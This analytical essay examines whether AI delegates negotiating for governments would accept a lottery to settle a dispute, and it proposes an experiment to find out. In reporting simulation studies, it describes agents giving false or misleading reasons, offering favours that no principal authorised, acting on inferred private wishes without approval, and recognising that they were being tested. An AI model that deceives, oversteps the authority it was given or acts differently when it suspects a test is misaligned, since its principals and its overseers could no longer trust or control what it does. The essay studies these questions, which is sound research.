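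## Instructing an AI delegate whose principals dislike chance

AI systems that bargain will usually do so on someone's behalf. Suppose A's government, the principal, sends an AI delegate to negotiate over the prize of 100, and B offers an even draw. The draw is worth 50 to A and a war is worth 30. A's leader could lose an election, though the delegate can't, and her dislike of lotteries could still determine whether the delegate accepts.

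A dislike of chance could prevent a lottery in four ways when an AI delegate negotiates for a government. The government could order the delegate to refuse any draw. The delegate could have picked up the dislike in training, either from human writing or from people rating its answers. The government could keep the right to reject whatever the delegate agrees to. And voters could blame the leader for a lost draw, whoever negotiated it. Only the second involves the model itself, so a developer who removed the dislike from the model would leave the other three in place.

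### Orders and unspoken wishes

An AI delegate would probably obey an order to refuse a lottery, whereas a human diplomat might ask the minister to reconsider. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. Refusing a lottery is not unethical, so a delegate has less reason to resist that order.

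The government might not need to give the order. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company in which AI agents assign work on behalf of four employees. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, must take different tasks, and one task means working with Bob. Both have told colleagues privately that they refuse to work with him because he has harassed them. Their agents can read these messages but are instructed only to handle the assignment without waiting for approval. Of 140 such agents, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. When Alice told her agent to get her the other task, the agents behaved much as before.

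An AI delegate with access to a minister's old messages might turn down a lottery because she once complained about gambling with national land. The minister might never learn that B had offered one.

The agents gave some private wishes more weight than others. In a follow-up of 32 runs, the researchers changed Alice's reason for avoiding Bob. She never ended up working with him when the reason was harassment, but she did in six of eight runs when it was his mannerisms and six of eight when it was his accent, even if she also threatened to resign. So a delegate might set aside a dislike of lotteries if it judged the dislike to be mere prejudice. But the runs were few, and the conditions also differed in how Alice's friends reacted.

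Orders also work better for some things than for others. Without a confidentiality instruction, 71 percent of the agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob. A general instruction cut this to 29 percent, and a strong, specific one to 1 percent. But adding an order never to lie on Alice's behalf left the agents making false claims about as often as before. "Never accept a draw" names a specific act, so it is probably easy to follow. An order to judge draws only by their expected value might work less well, because a delegate could find other faults with the draw and still believe it was obeying.

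### Models as neutral judges

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI delegate will accept a lottery that is worth more to its principal than fighting. In the closest work on models and chance, researchers ask models to choose between two patients who need the same kidney.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave models pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and let the models flip a coin instead of choosing. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, rarely chose the coin. Human respondents chose it significantly more often. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most of the models, but still much less than people did.

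A year later, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) reported what looked like the opposite result. The study tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some were tested both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. This time the two patients had the same medical prospects, but one had a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use. The models chose to decide randomly in 82.6 percent of trials, while 67.6 percent of people gave the kidney to the patient without that history.

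The scenarios changed along with the models, so the increase in lotteries may not mean that newer models are more inclined to use them. Hosseini and colleagues think the scenario explains the difference, because models choose readily when patients differ in age or health, and randomise when the only difference is past behaviour that the models treat as unfair to count. Running the 2025 scenarios on the 2026 models would show how much of the change comes from the models.

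Stronger models randomised more often in the 2026 study. In a further test of five configurations, the larger models chose randomly in 98 percent of trials and the smaller ones in 72 percent. GPT-5.5 always chose randomly, but GPT-5.4-mini did so only 41 percent of the time. Turning on extended reasoning raised the rate from 81.5 to 88 percent across the seven models that allowed the comparison. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout, which never randomised and almost always chose the patient without the bad habit.

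Some of these choices may reflect reluctance to judge the patients rather than enthusiasm for chance. When the researchers reworded the third option for five of the models, those models chose it 79 percent of the time when it read "decide randomly", 74 percent when it read "flip a coin", and 59 percent when it read "decline to choose", which involves no lottery. The rate of random choices also fell from 83 to 64 percent when the models answered each question separately, without access to their earlier answers.

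These results still count against the simplest version of the training explanation, in which models copy people's distaste for coin tosses. Keren and Teigen report that people objected to coin tosses most strongly in matters of life and death, and allocating a kidney is one of these. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that training on human approval could push models towards lotteries, since raters penalise answers that look discriminatory. They doubt this is the whole explanation, because the models also gave reasons why choosing by behaviour would be unfair.

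Training can change how often a model uses a coin. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices made by 132 people. None had used the coin before training, and all four used it in a substantial share of cases afterwards. But they did not learn when people would use it. More than 60 percent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped. A government could probably train a delegate to like or dislike lotteries in general, but teaching it which lotteries the government would accept looks harder.

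### Models with a side to defend

An AI delegate that agrees to a coin flip may lose the prize its principal wants, while a judge who flips a coin between two strangers loses nothing. In the simulated company, the agent that chaired the discussion sometimes proposed a coin flip to decide who would work with Bob. In one run, Bob's agent told Alice's and Carol's agents to stop applying rules and let the chair flip a coin. Alice's and Carol's agents usually refused coin flips. They objected to the procedure, but in their private reasoning they said their real concern was Bob.

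One of Carol's agents had decided not to reveal her reason for avoiding Bob, but later revealed it, reasoning that this would do much less harm than a coin flip. Only two runs included a coin flip, and in one of them the losing agent kept its claim to the other task.

The refusals do not show that the agents disliked chance, because refusing was often the right choice for them, even though the result looks like the human pattern of neutral parties proposing a lottery and interested ones refusing it. The agents faced no penalty if nobody took the task with Bob, and only 16 of the 70 main runs ended with both tasks properly staffed. If working with Bob would be a loss of 100 for Alice and an unfinished assignment a loss of 10, a fair coin would give her an average loss of 50, so her agent should let the talks fail. A legislator who does not expect a war refuses a draw for the same reason.

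The nine models in the study, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are newer than those in the kidney studies. The results also suggest that models' explanations of their own choices may not be reliable. Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons for wanting the other task. If a delegate says it turned down a draw because "the procedure is unclear", its principal may have to change the procedure and offer the draw again to find out whether that was the real reason.

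A model could also favour war without disliking lotteries. *CogBias* (2026) describes omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from doing nothing less harshly than equal harm from acting, and treats it as relevant whenever a model must choose whether to act. Agreeing to a draw that loses the province is an action, while letting talks collapse can seem like doing nothing, even when a war will follow. A delegate with this bias would be just as reluctant to sign a treaty that gave away half the province.

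Delegates that meet often may not need lotteries. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) had coding agents negotiate repeatedly for time on one shared machine. The agents traded favours, cited precedents and sometimes gave up an immediate advantage to honour an earlier deal. One wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Newer and more capable models did more of this, while older and smaller ones tended to use simple conventions such as letting the shortest job go first. These results are more encouraging about compliance than the case of the agent that ignored its lost coin flip, but machine time is easy to divide and the agents knew they would meet again.

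### A delegate that cannot have the last word

Suppose A's delegate has no aversion to chance and has proved to B that it will never break a promise. If A's government can still reject the result, B faces the same problem as with a legislature that votes after the draw. B should refuse the lottery if it thinks A's government is more than about 57 percent likely to reject a loss, even though A's delegate is honest.

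Delegates can also promise more than their principals have agreed to. Across all nine models in the simulated company, 31 of 180 agents offered the other data scientist a favour, such as a review or future help, that no employee had authorised. The offers almost never changed the result, perhaps because the other side doubted them or because the agents cared more about avoiding Bob.

A's government could solve this by giving up its veto before the draw. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of advanced models in simulated nuclear crises, cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. A promise to hand over a province could gain credibility in the same way, but the government would have to trust the delegate with the province.

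### Whether voters would blame the machine

In the earlier example, A's leader keeps office with a probability of 0.9 if A wins, 0.5 if it loses a war and 0.1 if it loses a draw, so she prefers war, which gives her a 0.70 chance overall. Let d be her chance of keeping office after her AI delegate loses a draw. A delegated draw then gives her

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × d = 0.45 + 0.5d.

If voters blame her as much as before, d is 0.1 and nothing changes. She becomes indifferent between the draw and war only when d reaches 0.5, at which point delegation has removed the whole difference between losing a draw and losing a war.

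Smaller shifts can still matter if she also cares about her country. The draw is worth 20 more to A than war, so she refuses it only if she values office enough to outweigh that difference. The table shows how much she would have to value office, on the scale where the prize is worth 100.

| Chance of keeping office after the delegate loses | Overall chance with the draw | She refuses the draw if office is worth more than |
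|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | No value is high enough |

The top row is plausible, because voters might think leaving a province to a machine and a coin is worse than leaving it to a coin alone. Delegation could also reduce her credit for winning. If a win by the delegate left her with a 0.8 chance instead of 0.9, d would have to reach 0.6 for her to be indifferent.

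There is little direct evidence on blame, and none of it concerns lotteries. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) ran two survey experiments on three representative American samples to test worries about how the public would blame judges who use advice from algorithms. The results did not support their hypotheses. This gives a leader little reason to count on an algorithm for protection from blame. But a judge who hears advice still makes the decision, whereas a delegate with full authority decides for the leader.

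People seem to use machines to distance themselves from decisions. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the work by Köbis and colleagues, reports that people requested more cheating when they could set a general goal or supply training examples instead of telling the machine what to do. A leader might likewise tell her delegate to "get the best result available" and hope that it accepts a lottery she would not dare to approve herself. However, the experiments measured only the behaviour of the people giving instructions, and voters may not accept that the leader was removed from the decision.

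A leader also cannot easily keep her veto and escape blame. If she approves the draw before the delegate signs, she has agreed to it herself, and Croco's work on wars suggests people punish leaders they hold responsible for the original choice. If she gives up the veto, she can say the delegate decided, but her opponents will ask who gave it that power. She would have the best excuse if a previous government had appointed the delegate.

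### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out whether models themselves dislike lotteries, researchers would need disputes that differ in the use of chance but give the principal the same expected payoff. They could use the running example, with two delegates bargaining over the prize and a computer that immediately holds the costly contest if they fail to agree. Refusing to settle would then lead to a loss, which it did not in the simulated company.

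Each delegate would receive one of three offers: half the prize, an even draw, or a ruling by an arbitrator who is equally likely to favour either side. All three are worth 50 on average, and the delegate would be told that its principal does not mind risk. The comparison between the draw and the ruling matters most, because both leave one side with nothing. If delegates accept the ruling but refuse the draw, their objection is to chance as a method. If they refuse both, the reason may only be the risk of losing everything, but that would not explain why they choose a contest with the same risk and an extra cost.

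The payoffs would stay the same in every test, but the stakes would be described as a parking space, a supply contract or a province. The principal would give one of four instructions: get the best result on average; the same instruction, plus an old message in which the principal complains about gambling; an explicit ban on lotteries; or explicit permission to accept them. If a model accepts lotteries under the plain instruction but refuses them after reading the old message, it is acting on what it infers the principal wants. A refusal under the plain instruction would point to training.

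Three offers, three stakes and four instructions make 36 combinations. With 400 disputes for each combination, or 14,400 per model, researchers could estimate each acceptance rate to within about five percentage points. That is feasible, since *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition with about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents with human-written prompts. The 400 disputes should use different stories, because models often give the same answer to the same prompt.

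The rival delegate should be a simple program that has already accepted the offer. Otherwise a model might refuse because it predicted that the other side would refuse. The computer should also enforce every result, so that compliance can be tested separately. Researchers could run a model before and after its training on people's ratings to separate the influence of human writing from that of human approval.

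Researchers would also have to check whether the models recognised the test. In 90 of 350 agent records, Taraz and colleagues found signs that the agent thought the people or the situation were made up. Two DeepSeek models produced 71 of those 90 records. A model that suspects its fairness is being tested might accept a coin toss that it would refuse in a real negotiation.

Studying the veto and the blame requires human subjects. People acting as principals could decide whether to ratify a draw their delegate had accepted, some before the draw and some after losing it. The survey suggested earlier, about leaders who lose the same islands by different methods, could add a draw that the leader's delegate agreed to with her approval and one that it agreed to under general authority. If respondents were as willing to keep her as leader after the delegate's draw as after the war, d would have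 reached the 0.5 in the example.
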